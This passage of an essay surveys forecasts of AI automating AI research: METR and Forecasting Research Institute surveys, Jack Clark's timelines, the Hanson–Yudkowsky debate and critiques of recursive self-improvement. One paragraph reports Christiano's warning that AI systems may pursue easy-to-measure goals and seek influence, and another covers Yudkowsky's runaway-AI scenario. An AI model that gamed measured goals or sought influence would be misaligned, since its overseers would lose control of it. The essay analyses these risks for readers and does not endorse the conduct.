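### A threefold acceleration by 2029

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey with a much more precise question. It worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who had excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

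The question was about effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half the compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent.

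Tripling the pace of progress is a very high bar. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 11-fold each year, with better chips multiplying it by roughly 1.5, extra investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. At three times that pace, a year would bring three 11-fold increases, or growth of about 1,400-fold. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. If chips and investment kept to their usual pace, algorithms would have to improve about 380-fold a year instead of 3-fold. A respondent could therefore expect AI to double the pace of progress and still answer 0 percent.

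The two years also have to start by January 2027. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace was about twice the earlier one, but that estimate uses a different baseline and covers a single company. Even if the whole field kept up that pace, it would not be enough for a "yes", which probably requires further acceleration. For example, a pace of twice the old one in 2027 and four times the old one in 2028 would qualify.

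Participants also gave probabilities conditional on specific AI achievements. If AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the median would be 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters, which would close most of the gap between the groups. Success on day-long tasks hardly changed either group's forecasts. The closest published test to the month-long condition is the 2026 study of open-ended research, which used six-day projects. Agents clearly failed in that study, but newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

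The experts and superforecasters disagreed more under another condition. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the survey's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. Since this condition assumes AI can do the research, the remaining disagreement is about whether unlimited research labor would be enough, given scarce compute and harder problems.

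These numbers are fragile because there were only eight experts, so the median is the average of the two middle answers. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. METR found signs that some participants had understood the definitions differently, and the experts' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

### Forecasts that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel has so far underestimated progress on benchmarks.

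In late 2025, panelists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5, but the institute had earlier found the same tendency to underestimate progress on three other benchmarks.

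Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that a model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to the medians forecast for the end of the year.

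Forecasters seem to be revising their views slowly. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual forecasters have also changed their views. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes an update partly to Claude Opus 4.5 and an OpenAI model from the same period beating expectations, and to their successors then doing so again.

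Faster-than-expected benchmark gains don't show that experts are also underestimating the feedback loop. Scores can rise faster because developers spend more or aim their training at the kind of task being tested. Hardly any forecasts about compounding itself have come due, so nobody has much of a track record on the question that matters most here.

The panel's longer-term forecasts define artificial general intelligence (AGI) demandingly, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together, these imply very roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. This forecast is compatible with AI research being automated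 decades earlier, although anyone who expects automated research to set off an intelligence explosion would presumably expect AGI to follow soon after.

Some newer surveys cover policy instead of forecasts. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. A person can favor that without expecting a runaway process, so the result is no reason to revise the earlier forecasts.

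### Forecasts by people close to the work

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a chance of about 60 percent that a frontier model could train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30 percent for 2027 (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). If the second figure means by the end of 2027, and it hasn't happened by then, the chance of it happening during 2028 is 30 out of 70, or 43 percent.

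Clark argues that AI progress is mostly methodical engineering, in which people scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it. AI has become very good at the individual tasks in this work. On a test of reproducing published research from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. Agents did less well at training small models to follow instructions and solve problems. Their models scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for the versions human teams produced.

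Clark does not expect full automation sooner because research needs some creativity, and by May AI had shown little of it. In one project, a Gemini model worked on about 700 open mathematical problems, and the mathematicians involved considered only one of its 13 solutions interesting. Clark's objection has since weakened. Genewein and colleagues list a proof by an OpenAI system that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. But a machine or an expert can check the answers to these problems too, and it is still unclear how far the same ability extends to choosing research directions.

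Clark's forecast could come true without any acceleration. A model that trained its successor alone, but no better than people would have, would satisfy the definition and show no improver gain. Clark also says that if the forecast fails, the failure would point to a fundamental deficiency in the current approach, which human invention would have to repair. This is useful because few forecasters say what it would mean if they were wrong.

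Some later forecasts give shorter timelines. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November that AI was a couple of months from matching the best humans at AI research and would match the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. The first prediction will soon be easy to check if people can agree on what counts as matching the best researchers.

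Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI on human feedback, has long warned that people could lose control of AI. In the 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano argued that training could push systems towards goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want, and that some systems could learn to seek influence. This warning concerns control more than compounding self-improvement, since people could lose control even if each generation of AI did not improve faster than the last.

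Many company employees share at least part of the concern. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. Nobody knows how many colleagues read it and declined to sign, so the number of signatures cannot replace a survey.

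Most of these people, or their employers, have a financial interest in the matter. Forecasts of imminent breakthroughs can attract investment, and Salvaggio notes that METR's report on Anthropic came out shortly before the company's planned stock-market listing at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. But asking governments for the means to slow down is not an obvious way to promote a product, even if stricter rules might also hold back competitors.

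### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected in 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over much of this in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that at some point a single AI system would become far more capable than everything around it within weeks or even hours. He expected this to happen through recursion, which begins when people give an AI the task "redesign your own cognitive algorithms", a phrase quoted in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*.

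Hanson thought this view misunderstood innovation, which he said mostly consists of many small improvements that spread from one firm to another. He expected that no project would get far ahead of the rest, and that the knowledge in a system would matter more than any clever design. He thought growth might well become much faster, but that this would happen across the whole economy, most likely because people had learned to copy human brains into computers.

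Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted large language models. So far, Hanson has been right that several developers would stay at similar levels and borrow each other's ideas, and that systems would need a vast amount of accumulated knowledge. But brain emulation has progressed much more slowly than AI. Hanson also admired Cyc, Lenat's project after EURISKO, in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. Language models instead learned such facts from text using one general method, which seems closer to Yudkowsky's view.

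The evidence so far favors Hanson on speed. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled over about a year. But Yudkowsky's scenario starts only once an AI can redesign itself, and METR also found that models could not yet make the most important contributions to training without people. The main prediction has therefore not been tested.

### Whether complexity slows the loop

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI now helps to improve AI but expects friction to erode the gains. For self-improvement to run away, the loop must be closed, each turn must bring bigger gains than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. Lambert thinks friction will prevent all three conditions from being met, and he calls the result "lossy self-improvement". He expects each further improvement to get harder as systems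 become more complex.

One source of friction is that agents optimize single scores, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In Lambert's view, over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially in gaining it without making the model worse at other things. Another source of friction is that agents running in parallel tend to have the same ideas. A researcher can direct three or four agents, perhaps even 30, but very few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Finally, people will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute.

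Lambert was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, when enthusiasm for AutoML was at its height, and recalls that it never changed the job. This fits the record of those years, when automated searches mostly saved computation within search spaces that people had designed. Lambert's experience is a weaker guide to language-model agents, which Lambert agrees are already transforming the work of engineers and researchers.

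The experiments support parts of Lambert's argument. In Auto-Research Arena, harnesses that coordinated teams of agents mostly did worse than one agent trying one change at a time, which suggests that extra agents add little on small problems. But the results of Claude Opus 5.5 in TasteVal are evidence against Lambert's claim that the best researchers' intuition will be the final bottleneck.

Lambert's main prediction is that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but that depends a good deal on the scale. A straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to exponential growth in training compute, because every doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. Anthropic's recent pace is 29 points a year. At the 6.5 points per natural-log unit used earlier, that equals the gain from an 87-fold increase in compute. Lambert could be right that progress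 is linear, and it could still be very fast. The prediction would fail if the line kept getting steeper.

### Many tools, or one self

In AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, describes recursive improvement as a process spread over many specialized tools and the people who combine them. He thinks the picture of one machine rewriting itself is out of date. Researchers once worked out by hand how each kind of network should adjust its parameters. Software such as Theano automated this, which let far more people build neural networks. AutoML and programs that write GPU kernels continue the same trend.

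In Drexler's account, no single tool needs to be generally intelligent. Removing one bottleneck brings only a small change, but he thinks removing all of them would be revolutionary.

This describes current practice well. AlphaEvolve's kernels, agents that write code and models that help prepare data all speed up different parts of the work, and people still connect them. But when Drexler says that incremental improvements "compound", he uses the word in a weaker sense than the one used for swap tests. Savings in different steps multiply even if each happens only once and later improvements come no faster. A swap test is also harder to run on a whole company, because the experimenters would have to give similar teams the same starting model and budget, but give some last year's tools and others this year's.

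Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Every automated loop uses a signal in place of human judgement, and a signal that works for code may not work for deciding which problem to study. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. Many copies of one model, trained on the same data, may converge on the same ideas instead of finding new ones.

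Part of this objection is about the word "self". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts an AI building an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement. The economists' condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on research effort and its results, not on whether a system improves itself, so a company of people and AI systems can satisfy it.

The claim about convergence is empirical, and the evidence for it is mixed. As Salvaggio points out, the agents in the study of open-ended research kept pursuing poor approaches. But agents that train models or run code get new information from every experiment, so their loop isn't closed like the one between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The objection is strongest where no experiment or proof checker can correct the model.

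### Disagreements about facts and about words

| Disagreement | What it turns on | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI that can replace researchers would triple the pace | Fact | Growth in effective compute once AI does most of the research |
| Whether one developer would pull far ahead | Fact | The leader's advantage as automation increases |
| Whether agents run out of new ideas | Fact | Long runs on problems without an automatic score |
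| Whether progress is linear or exponential | Partly the scale | A pace that keeps rising on the same index |
| Whether a company using AI tools is "self-improving" | Meaning | An agreed definition |
| Whether improvement has a "ceiling" | Mostly meaning | Stating the level, and the time allowed to reach it |

The last row accounts for much of the apparent conflict. Field expects physical limits to prevent unlimited growth, but reports that many researchers expect AI to go far beyond human intelligence if it becomes good enough at AI development. Lambert rejects a fast takeoff, but thinks progress in the coming years could still produce a system able to replace most remote workers. The two positions agree on whether gains can continue forever, but differ on whether progress will accelerate by itself and how far it will go before friction stops it.

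Genewein and colleagues do not take a position on whether growth will continue or level off. They call sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems usually bend such curves into an S-shape long before they approach infinity. But AI has only just begun to automate AI research, and nobody knows where the curve will bend. They are also uncertain how abilities will grow with effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, abilities would grow tenfold too if they were proportional to it, but would progress only steadily if each new ability required exponentially more compute.
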